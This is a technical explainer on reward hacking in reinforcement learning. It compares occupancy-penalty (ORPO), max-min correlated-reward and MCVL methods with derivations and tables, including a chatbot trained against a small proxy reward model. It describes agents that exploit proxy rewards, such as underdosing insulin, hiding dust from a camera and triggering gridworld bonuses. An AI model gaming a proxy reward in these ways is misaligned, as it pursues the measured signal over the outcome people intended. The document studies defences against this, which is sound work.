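Liu and colleagues find the minimum with Lagrange multipliers. A shorter route to the same answer splits both the reward and the density ratio into a part that follows the normalized proxy $\tilde Z$ and a remainder. Any reward in the set has the form $Z = r\tilde Z + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,U$, where $U$ has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation with $\tilde Z$. The density ratio satisfies $L - 1 = \tilde G\tilde Z + W$, where $\tilde G$ is the proxy gain in standard deviations. The remainder $W$ is also uncorrelated with $\tilde Z$, and its variance is $\chi^2 - \tilde G^2$. The true gain is therefore

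$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}}[(L-1)Z] = r\tilde G + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}}[W U].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last average is lowest when $U$ points exactly against $W$. This gives the worst reward and the guaranteed gain:

$$Z^* = r\tilde Z - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\frac{L - 1 - \tilde G \tilde Z}{\sqrt{\chi^2 - \tilde G^2}}, \qquad G \;\ge\; r\tilde G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \tilde G^2}.$$

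The worst reward keeps a share of the proxy and subtracts value wherever the policy spends more extra time than the proxy accounts for.

The earlier four-state example, where the proxy has a correlation of 0.5 and training doubles the rate of leaving C for D, shows the formula at work:

| State | Density ratio | Proxy reward | Worst reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −1 |
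| C | 0.67 | −1 | +1 |
| D | 1.33 | +1 | −1 |

In that example, the last column is exactly the true reward. The formula guarantees that the policy loses at most 0.083, which is its actual loss, while the original theorem allows a loss of 0.122.

In state-action pairs that the base policy never visits, the correlation imposes no limit at all, and the worst reward can be arbitrarily low.

### The same improvements, ranked differently

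Dividing the new bound by $r$ makes it easy to compare with ORPO's objective. With the proxy reward in standard deviations, the two are

$$\text{max-min: } \tilde G - \frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\sqrt{\chi^2 - \tilde G^2}, \qquad \text{ORPO: } \tilde G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

The first term is the same in both objectives. In the second term, the max-min objective has a larger multiplier than ORPO, 0.75 instead of 0.6 at $r = 0.8$ and 3.2 instead of 0.95 at $r = 0.3$. But it multiplies a smaller quantity, because subtracting $\tilde G^2$ removes the part of the change in occupancy that follows the proxy, a part that ORPO does penalize.

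The next table gives the guaranteed true gain for $r = 0.8$ and a proxy gain of 1.

| χ² divergence | Max-min guarantee | ORPO guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| 10 | −1.00 | −1.12 |

The max-min guarantee is never lower, because it is the exact minimum over the set. Yet both guarantees cross zero at the same point. For a positive proxy gain, the max-min guarantee is positive when

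$$r^2\tilde G^2 > (1-r^2)(\chi^2 - \tilde G^2).$$

Adding $(1-r^2)\tilde G^2$ to both sides gives $\tilde G^2 > (1-r^2)\chi^2$, which is ORPO's condition. If the proxy gain is zero or negative, neither guarantee is positive.

This follows from the earlier picture of rewards as vectors, in which a reward's length is its standard deviation and the proxy has length 1. At $r = 0.8$, ORPO's set is a ball of radius 0.6 around the proxy's tip. Tangent lines from the origin touch this ball at a distance of 0.8, and the points of contact are the correlated rewards of Liu and colleagues, scaled down to length 0.8. The ball also contains many other points, so ORPO's bound is looser. But both sets span the same cone, so a policy that gains under every reward in one set also gains under every reward in the other.

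The max-min objective therefore certifies no additional policies as improvements, but it can choose differently from ORPO among the policies that both certify. For example, at $r = 0.8$, one policy might have a proxy gain of 1 and a $\chi^2$ divergence of 1, and another a proxy gain of 1.5 and a divergence of 3. ORPO ranks the second higher, with a guarantee of 0.58 against 0.50, while the max-min objective ranks the first higher, with a guarantee of 0.80 against 0.68. The first policy's true gain is exactly 0.80 under every reward in the set, while the second's ranges from 0.68 to 1.72, so someone who did not expect the worst case might well choose the second.

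### Rewards made of known features

The worst correlated reward may be one that no designer would want. To exclude such rewards, Liu and colleagues offer a second version, linear max-min, for true rewards that are weighted sums of known features. In traffic, the features are speed, acceleration and the gap to the car in front. The adversary chooses only the weights, which must be non-negative and preserve the correlation with the proxy. With three features, fixing the correlation and the scale leaves at most one number free, whereas in the general version the adversary chooses a separate reward for every state-action pair.

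At each training step, the algorithm rescales and mixes the features so that they are uncorrelated under the base policy. Each weight in the worst-case reward then has a simple formula, and a numerical solver finds the three multipliers that enforce the constraints. The algorithm keeps the weights on the mixed features nonnegative, which is not quite the same as keeping the original weights nonnegative. The base policy has to visit situations varied enough to distinguish the features.

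The designer can read the worst weights to see which part of the reward a policy is most exposed to. For the linear max-min policy in traffic, the final weights were 0.64 for speed, 0.07 for acceleration and 0.76 for the gap between cars. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gap is the most exposed feature. During training, however, acceleration had by far the largest weight and the gap had almost none. The mixing of features may explain the discrepancy, but it also makes the weights harder to interpret than they are meant to be.

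Liu and colleagues acknowledge other limitations of this version. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of features, and the usual shortcut of discarding minor directions could badly distort the worst reward. Someone must also know the right features to use. The insulin simulator has many health measures, and choosing among them takes medical expertise. The gridworld's reward has no natural features.

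### True and proxy returns

Liu and colleagues tested both versions in the four simulators from the earlier experiments and on a small chatbot. The chatbot's proxy reward came from a 70-million-parameter reward model, and its "true" reward came from an 8-billion-parameter one. They compared both versions with ORPO and with a version of ORPO whose discriminator they trained much more thoroughly, as they did for their own methods. Each cell gives the true return, with the proxy return in brackets. Insulin's true returns are in thousands, and the traffic returns are on a different scale from those of Laidlaw and colleagues.

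| | Base policy | ORPO | ORPO, fully trained discriminator | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 (1,474) | −666 (1,543) | −799 (1,501) | −750 (1,547) | −675 (1,522) |
| Insulin | −79.7 (−118) | −49.7 (−68) | −48.3 (−60) | −48.2 (−66) | – |
| Pandemic | −12.01 (−12.01) | −12.84 (−10.61) | −11.06 (−11.06) | −11.01 (−11.01) | −9.90 (−5.93) |
| Gridworld | 5.96 (6.37) | 9.10 (9.10) | 7.96 (7.96) | 8.24 (8.24) | – |
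| Chatbot | 15.97 (−0.29) | 16.51 (−0.23) | – | 16.32 (−0.21) | – |

Neither approach is better overall on true reward. ORPO did better than max-min in the traffic, gridworld and chatbot environments, where max-min achieved only 65% to 75% of ORPO's improvement over the base policy. In the pandemic simulator, ORPO led to reward hacking, with a higher proxy return but a lower true return than the base policy, while max-min raised both returns. In the insulin simulator, max-min did slightly better.

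In the insulin and pandemic simulators, ORPO with a fully trained discriminator nearly matched max-min, so the better discriminator, rather than the new objective, accounts for almost all of max-min's lead over ordinary ORPO there. In traffic and the gridworld, training the discriminator thoroughly lowered ORPO's true return, and max-min recovered part of the loss.

Linear max-min almost matched ORPO in traffic and had the best true return in the pandemic simulator, −9.90. (The normalized results in the same paper imply about −9.1, which would also be the best.) Its pandemic result came despite a large political cost, which accounts for the gap between its proxy and true returns. The proxy omits that cost, so it was not among the features linear max-min trained on.

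### Worst-case returns

The max-min method optimizes worst-case return, so its lead on this measure is largely expected. Liu and colleagues scored each policy under the worst reward at the correlation they had selected for that task, and normalized the results so that the base policy scores 0.

| | Correlation r | ORPO | ORPO, fully trained discriminator | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
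| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 | −11,900 |
| Insulin | 0.9 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 | – |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 | −682,000 |
| Gridworld | 0.4 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 | – |
| Chatbot | 0.4 | −1.84 | – | −0.10 | – |

Max-min reduced the worst-case loss by a factor of about 70 in traffic and more than 80,000 in the pandemic simulator. But every entry in the table is negative, so none of these policies is guaranteed to improve on the base policy. The base policy would have scored higher on the max-min objective than the policies trained to maximize it. In traffic, insulin and the pandemic simulator, training started from the base policy, so the agents moved away from a solution that was better by that objective. Their true returns still rose because the actual true rewards were far from the worst ones.

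The largest losses also depend heavily on the estimated density ratios. A loss of 5.3 million corresponds to a $\chi^2$ divergence of about 55 trillion under the formula for the worst-case return. Numbers this large probably reflect a few state-action pairs with enormous estimated ratios.

The table leaves out pairs that the base policy never visited, where the worst reward has no lower limit. In the gridworld, ORPO with the fully trained discriminator scores better than max-min, but it spends 0.003% of its time in such pairs, compared with 0.001% for max-min. Liu and colleagues argue that the lower figure makes max-min more robust. However, the reward in unvisited pairs would have to be about 13,500 standard deviations below average for this difference to reverse the ranking.

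The worst-case results are far less extreme when the reward must be a weighted sum of features. The next table shows results for either the proxy's features or the true reward's features, some of which were not used in training.

| | ORPO | ORPO, fully trained discriminator | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, proxy's features | −0.69 | −0.44 | −0.06 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, true features | −0.83 | −0.45 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
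| Pandemic, proxy's features | −2.41 | −1.36 | −1.11 | 0.65 |
| Pandemic, true features | −2.65 | −1.36 | −1.11 | −0.17 |

Restricting the true reward to weightings of these features reduces ORPO's worst-case loss in traffic from 19,600 to less than 1, so nearly all of the original loss came from rewards that no such weighting could produce. Linear max-min is the only method with a positive worst case, but it loses that advantage when the true reward includes features it did not train on. Max-min's scores hardly change between the two sets of features.

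Liu and colleagues also scored the policies on 1,000 random weightings of the true features at each of several correlations. In both simulators, max-min had the highest average return and the lowest variance over much of the range of correlations, though linear max-min was ahead at some. This is better evidence of robustness than the worst-case scores, because neither method trained on the average of these rewards.

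For rewards more complex than weighted sums, such as neural networks, the worst reward may have no formula, and a designer would then have to train the adversary alongside the agent. Both versions also need the proxy, the base policy and the correlation in advance, and do not update them with new information. Liu and colleagues suggest using the worst weights to decide which parts of a proxy to correct. They also consider training on many sampled rewards at once. This would be more direct, but a small sample could miss important errors and a large one would make training much slower.

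## The limits set by the base policy and the penalty strength

Both ORPO and the max-min method require the designer to choose a base policy and a number that sets how far to trust the proxy. This number is the penalty strength λ in ORPO and the correlation $r$ in max-min. A poor choice of base policy or number can allow reward hacking or prevent any improvement.

### States the base policy never visits

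Theorem 5.1 gives no guarantee for a policy that enters state-action pairs the base policy never visits. New behavior there could be excellent or disastrous, and the designer cannot determine which from the base policy's data.

The tomato gridworld has two narrow hallways, one leading to the sprinkler and the other to a tomato. If a base policy never entered either hallway, the KL and χ² divergences would be infinite for any policy that did, and an agent trained with an occupancy penalty would avoid both the tomato and the sprinkler. The base policy in the actual experiments was trained on the true reward, which encourages visiting the tomato. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that if the only way to beat the base policy is to visit a new state-action pair, no policy can have a positive guarantee.

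In practice the penalty for a new state is finite. To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues cap how much it can change the reward at each step. In the pandemic simulator the cap was 0.1, and the proxy reward's standard deviation under the base policy was 0.08. The penalty for a lockdown pattern that the base policy never produced was therefore at most 1.25 standard deviations per step, and a hack that gained more than that would still have raised the agent's total reward. The caps in the other three simulators were at least 20,000 standard deviations, so they had little effect.

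Liu and colleagues found that ORPO agents in the traffic simulator spent 0.038% of their time in state-action pairs that the base policy never visited. The figure fell to 0.018% with a fully trained discriminator, and max-min agents spent no time in such pairs. They found no such pairs for any method in the insulin and pandemic simulators, but they suspect that their discriminators may have failed to detect rare events.

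### Weak, deterministic and narrow base policies

The guarantee is relative to the base policy, so its value depends on how good that policy is. Laidlaw and colleagues show in a corollary that if the base policy's true return is within $\epsilon$ standard deviations of the best possible, the trained policy's is within $\epsilon$ minus the guaranteed gain. A guarantee of no loss therefore ensures near-optimal behavior when $\epsilon = 0.2$, but allows a policy five standard deviations below the best possible return when $\epsilon = 5$.

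Making up a large shortfall with a guarantee also requires a large departure from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gain is at most

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

At $r = 0.8$, the largest guaranteed gain in standard deviations is half the square root of the χ² divergence, so guaranteeing a gain of two standard deviations requires a divergence of at least 16. At $r = 0.3$, the same guarantee requires a divergence of about 170.

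If the base policy is deterministic, the state-action guarantee covers only the base policy itself. A deterministic policy, such as a fixed control rule, always takes the same action in a given state, so any other action there creates a state-action pair that the base policy never visits. To stay within the guarantee, a trained policy must copy the base policy's action in the starting state. It then reaches the same next states with the same probabilities, must copy the action there too, and so on. If both rewards depend on the state alone, the state-only guarantee is less restrictive, because the agent can use new actions as long as they lead to states that the base policy visits.

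The base policies in the four simulators largely avoid this difficulty. Three are neural networks that imitate other controllers, and such networks normally give every action some probability, while the gridworld's base policy acts at random 10% of the time. A designer could add randomness to a fixed rule, but this helps much more with single steps than with sequences. With four actions and a 10% chance of choosing at random, the base policy takes any particular unfavored action 2.5% of the time. A trained policy that always takes it has a density ratio of 40 for that step. If reaching the end of a hallway takes five such actions in a row, the base policy succeeds about once in 100 million attempts, and a penalty based on χ² would still be too large for the trip to be worthwhile.

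ORPO also has to rerun the base policy in the agent's environment at every training iteration. Having only a fixed set of recordings creates a further problem, because they may cover a narrow range of conditions. If all the recorded driving took place in dry weather, the first snowfall would look like a departure from the base policy even though the agent did not cause the snow.

### What the sensors leave out

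An occupancy penalty can respond only to differences that appear in the discriminator's input. Suppose a robot vacuum's camera shows a clean floor 60% of the time under the base policy, and the floor really is clean at those times. Training on a proxy that rewards a clean-looking floor teaches the robot to sweep dust under the rug, and the camera now shows a clean floor 70% of the time. The χ² divergence is only 0.04 when measured on camera images, but it is infinite when measured on the real state of the room, because the base policy never put dust under the rug.

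The guarantee still applies to camera images if the images alone determine both rewards. Here the true reward depends on what is under the rug, so the guarantee does not apply. Adding more sensors would help with this hack, but it would also make the discriminator's task harder. In the 2024 insulin experiments, the penalty worked better with fewer inputs.

### Choosing λ without the true reward

The theoretical strength, $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, depends on a correlation, $r$, that the designer usually cannot measure. In their 2024 preprint, Laidlaw and colleagues tried a rule that does not need $r$. The designer trains agents at a range of penalty strengths, measures each agent's occupancy divergence from the base policy, and picks the $\lambda$ at which the divergence drops most. Hacking takes an agent far from the base policy, so a sudden drop suggests that agents trained at that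 strength no longer hack.

In the insulin simulator the rule chose badly. These are true rewards in thousands, for KL penalties:

| | λ chosen by the rule | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| State occupancy | −158.7 | −58.4 |
| State-action occupancy | −181.7 | −48.9 |

The base policy scored −72.6. Both agents chosen by the rule lost more than twice as much, so they had hacked the reward. They still did far better than the unpenalized agent, which scored −599.0, and the penalty prevented about four fifths of the damage.

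The rule makes most sense where an agent either hacks or doesn't, as in traffic, where a car either merges or parks. Insulin doses can shrink gradually, and the true reward in the insulin simulator also changed gradually with λ. The steepest fall in divergence there could easily come while the agent was still giving the patient too little insulin.

Another option is to start from 20% of $\sigma$, which was the best χ² penalty strength in all four simulators. But finding that figure required access to the true reward, and four tasks with known hacks are weak evidence for a general rule.

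### Choosing the correlation

Liu and colleagues searched over $r$ instead. They trained max-min policies at nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and calculated each policy's worst-case return. They say they chose the $r$ whose policy had the best worst-case return. Unlike the choice of λ in the original ORPO experiments, this calculation does not use the true reward. The next table shows the resulting true returns.

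| | Base policy | Values of r at which max-min beat it | Chosen r | Return at chosen r | Best return at any r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.3 | −750 | −733 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.9 | −48.2 | −33.3 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.7 | −11.01 | −11.01 |
| Gridworld | 5.96 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 8.24 | 8.24 |

The policies trained at the chosen values of $r$ all beat the base policy, which is encouraging because no single $r$ did so in all four simulators. However, the choice for the gridworld does not follow the stated rule. The rule would have selected $r = 0.2$, which gave a better worst-case return than the chosen value (−0.72 against −1.37) and a true return of 7.79.

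The rule is flawed because it scores each policy at a different $r$. A higher $r$ allows fewer possible true rewards, so the worst-case return is usually higher. In traffic, the same policy, trained at $r = 0.3$, has a worst-case return of −2,795 when scored at $r = 0.1$, −268 at 0.3, and −22 at 0.9. At $r = 1$ the worst-case return equals the normalized proxy return, and the rule would favor trusting the proxy completely.

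Scoring every policy at the same $r$ removes this bias but can still rank a worse policy higher. In the gridworld, when both policies are scored at $r = 0.4$, the one trained at $r = 0.1$ scores −1.12 and the chosen one scores −1.37. The policy trained at $r = 0.1$ had a true return of only 0.13, compared with 8.24 for the chosen policy.

Liu and colleagues suggest that designers who know nothing about $r$ start with a moderate value, because training at 0.3 or 0.4 gave good results across a range of test correlations in traffic and the gridworld. Their results in the other two simulators do not support this suggestion. At those values, max-min scored about −19.2 in the pandemic simulator and −118.3 and −113.5 in the insulin simulator, all well below the base policy.

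At $r = 0.1$, the trained agents earned less true reward than the base policy in every simulator. In theory, a low $r$ is cautious because it allows for more kinds of error in the proxy, and an agent that optimized the max-min objective exactly would at worst keep the base policy. The agents probably did worse because training failed to find the policy that the theory describes, as probably also happened with the strongest ORPO penalties.

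Liu and colleagues also ran ORPO at the λ that the formula gives for each $r$. The factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ falls from 0.995 at $r = 0.1$ to 0.44 at $r = 0.9$, so these runs tested only strengths between 44% and 100% of $\sigma$. ORPO beat the base policy at seven of the nine values in traffic, six in insulin, two in the pandemic simulator and none in the gridworld, where every return was below 1. In the original gridworld sweep, however, ORPO with a state-action penalty beat the base policy at one or both of the two strengths tested in this range, so implementation details evidently matter as much as the formula.

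### Estimating the correlation from labels

Liu and colleagues recommend estimating $r$ from a sample of the base policy's behavior when designers can obtain the true reward for some state-action pairs, perhaps by asking experts. Fisher's z-transformation, a standard method, gives a confidence interval for $r$, and a cautious designer can use the lower end of that interval.

If 100 labeled pairs show a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.71. This uncertainty makes little difference for ORPO, whose penalty strength would be $0.89\sigma$ at the low end of the interval and $0.70\sigma$ at the high end. But the max-min multiplier, $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$, is about twice as large at the low end as at the high end. The interval also assumes independent samples, whereas consecutive steps of a simulation are usually very similar, so a designer would need to draw the pairs from many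 separate runs.

Rare errors are harder to deal with. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8, but all of the proxy's error lies in one state-action pair that the base policy visits one ten-thousandth of the time. A sample of 100 pairs has a 99% chance of missing it. If it does, the two rewards agree perfectly in the sample, the estimated correlation is 1, and the formula sets λ to 0. Hacks often exploit this kind of error, so a random sample of ordinary behavior is a poor way to look for them.

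Liu and colleagues also propose, but do not test, a method based on regret. For each $r$, a policy's regret is the gap between its worst-case return and the highest worst-case return any policy can achieve at that $r$. The designer would choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret over all values of $r$. This method avoids the changing test that affects their original rule because it compares each policy with what is achievable at the same $r$.

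For any choice of $r$, the designer can calculate the guarantee for a finished policy and reject the policy if the guarantee is negative. This test would be safe but very strict. With the correlations Liu and colleagues chose, every ORPO and max-min policy in their main comparison would have failed it, including those that clearly improved the true return.

### When no penalty strength works

Tuning λ can help only if some value of λ ranks the desired policy above both the base policy and a hacking policy. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski often found no such value in the gridworld comparisons of *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (June 2026), where they trained the desired policy on the true reward.

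Write $J$ for a policy's proxy return and $D$ for its divergence from the base policy. The base policy incurs no penalty, so the desired policy beats it when $J_{\text{des}} - \lambda D_{\text{des}} > J_{\text{base}}$, or

$$\lambda < \frac{J_{\text{des}} - J_{\text{base}}}{D_{\text{des}}}.$$

The desired policy beats the hack when $J_{\text{des}} - \lambda D_{\text{des}} > J_{\text{hack}} - \lambda D_{\text{hack}}$. If the hack is further from the base policy, this means

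$$\lambda > \frac{J_{\text{hack}} - J_{\text{des}}}{D_{\text{hack}} - D_{\text{des}}}.$$

(The paper prints this last condition with the inequality reversed. It is probably a typing error, but it would affect the results if the code contained it too.)

Suppose the base, desired and hacking policies have proxy returns of 0, 10 and 50, and the last two have divergences of 2 and 6. The first condition requires λ to be below $10/2 = 5$ and the second requires it to be above $40/4 = 10$, so no λ satisfies both.

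| λ | Base policy | Desired policy | Hacking policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 26 |
| 7 | 0 | −4 | 8 |
| 9 | 0 | −8 | −4 |
| 12 | 0 | −14 | −22 |

The hack has the highest score until λ reaches 8.3, and the base policy has the highest score from then on.

Together, the two conditions imply that when the hack has the higher proxy return, a suitable λ exists only if the desired policy gains more proxy reward per unit of divergence than the hack does. In the example, the desired policy gains 5 per unit, less than the hack's 8.3.

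If $D$ is the square root of the χ² divergence, the same ratio determines whether Theorem 5.1 guarantees an improvement. A hack lowers the true return, so its ratio cannot exceed the theorem's threshold. A desired policy with a lower ratio than the hack is therefore also below the threshold. At the theoretical λ, the base policy scores at least as high as both, so the penalty prevents the hack, as the theorem guarantees, but also rejects the desired policy.

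### The results in four gridworlds

Opryshko and colleagues ran the test in four gridworlds. In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upward, but a faulty cell gives a bonus that leads it to push the box down. Absent Supervisor has a shortcut that the proxy reward penalizes only when a supervisor is present. In the tomato task, a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable.

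The researchers trained the base policy in a version of each gridworld without the opportunity to hack, the hacking policy on the proxy reward, and the desired policy on the true reward. All three agents were deterministic at first. Each learned a value for every action and would normally take the one with the highest value. The researchers added randomness either by choosing actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their values (softmax) or by taking a random action 5% of the time. They estimated returns and occupancies from 1,000 runs of each policy.

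The table shows the percentage of ten random seeds for which a suitable λ existed.

| Source of randomness | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random actions | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random actions | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

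A suitable λ existed in 42 of the 160 cases, about a quarter. The test was lenient in allowing a different λ for each seed, whereas a designer would want one value that works reliably.

In Rocks and Diamonds, where the test always failed, the hack yields an especially high proxy reward. A diamond is worth 1 per step, and the switch raises the apparent value of a rock from −1 to 10. If the hack earns ten times as much extra proxy reward as the desired policy, no λ will work unless the hack is also more than ten times as far from the base policy as the desired policy is.

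The source of randomness had a large effect. In Box Moving, the same trained agents gave 0% with softmax and 40% to 60% with random actions, but softmax did better in Absent Supervisor. How often the base policy takes each unusual action can therefore determine whether a suitable λ exists, even when its preferred behavior stays the same.

### Policies the test left out

Opryshko and colleagues compared three fixed policies and did not train any agents with ORPO, so their test leaves out policies that move only part of the way towards the desired behavior.

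Suppose an agent can divide its time freely among ordinary work, a better way of working, and a hack. The base policy spends 13.5% of its time on the better way and 0.25% on the hack. The KL divergence from the base policy is then 2 for an agent that always works the better way and 6 for one that always hacks, as in the earlier example. The proxy reward is 10 for the better way, 50 for the hack and −1.7 for ordinary work, so the base policy's proxy return is about 0. The true reward is 1 for the better way, −1 for the hack and 0 for ordinary work. No value of λ ranks full-time use of the better way above both the base policy and full-time hacking.

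The formula used earlier for the robot vacuum's suction setting, with $e^{\tilde R/\lambda}$ as the multiplier, gives the best available policy under a KL penalty:

| | Time on the better way | Time on the hack | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 13.5% | 0.25% | 0.133 |
| λ = 10 | 25.2% | 25.2% | 0.000 |
| λ = 20 | 21.4% | 2.9% | 0.185 |
| λ = 50 | 16.4% | 0.7% | 0.158 |

A penalty strength λ of 20 or 50 improves the true return, although no λ would be suitable according to the three-policy test. The base policy already uses the better method fairly often and hardly ever uses the hack, so a modest increase in use of the better method incurs only a small penalty, while the same increase in use of the hack incurs a much larger one.

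Partial moves help less when the penalty uses the square root of χ². Going halfway from the base policy to the desired one halves both the proxy gain and the penalty, so if the full move scores below the base policy, every partial move in that direction does too. An agent would have to find a different direction, which may or may not exist depending on the environment. In the original tomato gridworld, ORPO agents beat their base policy.

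A weaker version of the criticism therefore holds. In many of these cases, an occupancy penalty cannot lead an agent all the way to the desired policy, because some other policy scores higher at every λ. Testing whether the penalty can still produce a useful improvement would require training agents with it in the same gridworlds.

### Screening what the agent learns from

Opryshko and colleagues propose Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), which checks new experiences before the agent learns from them instead of comparing the agent with a base policy. For each experience it checks (a state, an action, a reward and the next state), the program trains two copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It then scores both policies using the agent's current estimates of rewards and future value. The agent keeps the experience only if including it does not lower the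 score. To save time, the program runs this check only when a reward differs noticeably from the agent's prediction.

If the scores are always within $\epsilon$ of the true return, accepting an experience can leave the trained copy's true return at most $2\epsilon$ below its counterpart's. In the four gridworlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, MCVL agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual in the robot-control tasks.

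MCVL needs initial data that contain no hacking, so that the agent's first estimates reflect the intended task. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected these data in versions with the hack removed, which a designer can do only after identifying the hack. In the robot tasks, random behavior was enough because it was unlikely to trigger the hacks. Without this initial training, MCVL gave no protection in Box Moving, but 300 steps of it were enough for every seed.

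The initial data may account for much of MCVL's success. A simpler version, which learned a reward model from those data, froze it and accepted every experience, matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly where the frozen model contained errors. MCVL has the same trouble with sensors as an occupancy penalty does. In the tomato task, it worked only when the researchers gave it a model of the environment that tracked which tomatoes were really wet. If the agent has already learned to value a hack, MCVL will not reject experiences that encourage that hack.

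### Steering away from a known hack

Sometimes a designer has no trustworthy base policy but does have an example of what to avoid, since training on the proxy without a penalty may produce one. For this case, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024 to reverse the sign of the penalty and reward the agent for being different from the hacking policy:

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) + \lambda\, D\big(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\pi_{\text{hack}}}\big).$$

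They tested this in all four simulators, along with a version that rewards differences in action probabilities. The action version did better in the insulin and pandemic simulators. Its insulin agent was the one that beat training on the true reward, with a score of −10.4. These results give no general reason to prefer occupancy over actions when steering away from a hack.

The action version may have succeeded because of how the hacks work. The insulin hack is to give small doses repeatedly, so acting differently means giving larger ones, which the patient needs. In the pandemic simulator, the hacking agent keeps strict lockdowns in place, so acting differently means relaxing them.

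Reversing the sign also removes the theoretical protection. Adding a KL divergence, instead of subtracting it, is equivalent to judging a policy by the best reward in a set around the proxy instead of the worst, so a high score no longer guarantees a minimum true return. The agent earns the bonus for any behavior unlike the known hack, including a different hack. A car that learns to avoid parking on the ramp could drive along it at walking pace and hold up the cars behind it almost as badly. The designer could add each new hack to the list and train again, but this could take any number of rounds, and someone has to recognize the hack each time.

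## Chatbots and language-model agents

When a chatbot writes one answer to one prompt, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the discount factor is 0. The chatbot's answers don't affect which prompts it receives, so two policies can differ only in their answers. The action and occupancy penalties are therefore the same.

Laidlaw and colleagues state this as Lemma A.6. If $\mu_0(s)$ is the share of prompts that are $s$, the occupancy of a prompt and an answer is $\mu_0(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$. The density ratio is then

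$$\frac{\mu_0(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu_0(s)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)} = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)}.$$

Each prompt's share cancels in the density ratio, so the divergence between occupancies equals the average divergence between answer distributions. This holds for KL, χ² and any other divergence that depends only on that ratio. For a chatbot of this kind, the designer only has to choose between KL and χ².

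### Answers as sequences of tokens

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so designers can also treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Lemma A.7 shows that the KL penalties on actions and on state occupancy are the same in this setup, even though an early token affects all the later states.

Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The density ratio for a text and its next token is therefore the product of the ratios for all the tokens up to that point, and its logarithm is a sum:

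$$\log \frac{\mu_\pi(s_t, a_t)}{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(s_t, a_t)} = \sum_{i=0}^{t} \log \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

The occupancy KL is the average of this sum over all steps $t$, with weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. Token $i$ appears in the sum at step $i$ and at every later step, and those weights add up to $\gamma^i$. The occupancy KL is therefore

$$D = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid s_i)\big)\Big] = \frac{A}{1-\gamma},$$

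where $A$ is the average action KL. This is the largest value that the general inequality between the two KLs allows. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an action KL of 0.01 at every token, the average action KL is 0.01 and the occupancy KL is 1. The factor of 100 is the same for every policy, so a designer can absorb it into $\lambda$.

The lemma does not extend to χ², which depends on the product of the ratios rather than the sum of their logarithms. Suppose the χ² divergence is 0.01 at each token, whatever came before. The divergence between whole answers of $n$ tokens is then $1.01^n - 1$, which is 1.7 for 100 tokens, 144 for 500 and about 21,000 for 1,000. Adding up the token divergences would give 1, 5 and 10. A designer who uses χ² therefore has to decide whether to compare tokens or whole answers, and comparing whole answers penalizes long ones far more heavily.

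### The chatbot experiment

Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and χ² penalties on a small chatbot with 1.4 billion parameters. The base policy was the chatbot after ordinary training on example answers. The proxy was a 70-million-parameter reward model fitted to preference data, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. Since occupancy and action penalties coincide here, the researchers could compute the divergence from the models' probabilities without a discriminator. They penalized the χ² divergence rather than its square root, so the theoretical formula for $\lambda$ does not apply directly.

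They tested each penalty at nine strengths, with five seeds per strength. The base policy scored 16.37, and an unpenalized chatbot scored 9.16. The table gives the median true reward and the standard deviation across seeds.

| λ | χ² penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 ± 0.68 | 8.80 ± 2.24 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 ± 3.27 | 9.48 ± 1.02 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 8.84 ± 0.42 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 ± 0.08 | 14.22 ± 2.81 |
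| 0.008 | 16.71 ± 0.11 | 12.73 ± 2.75 |
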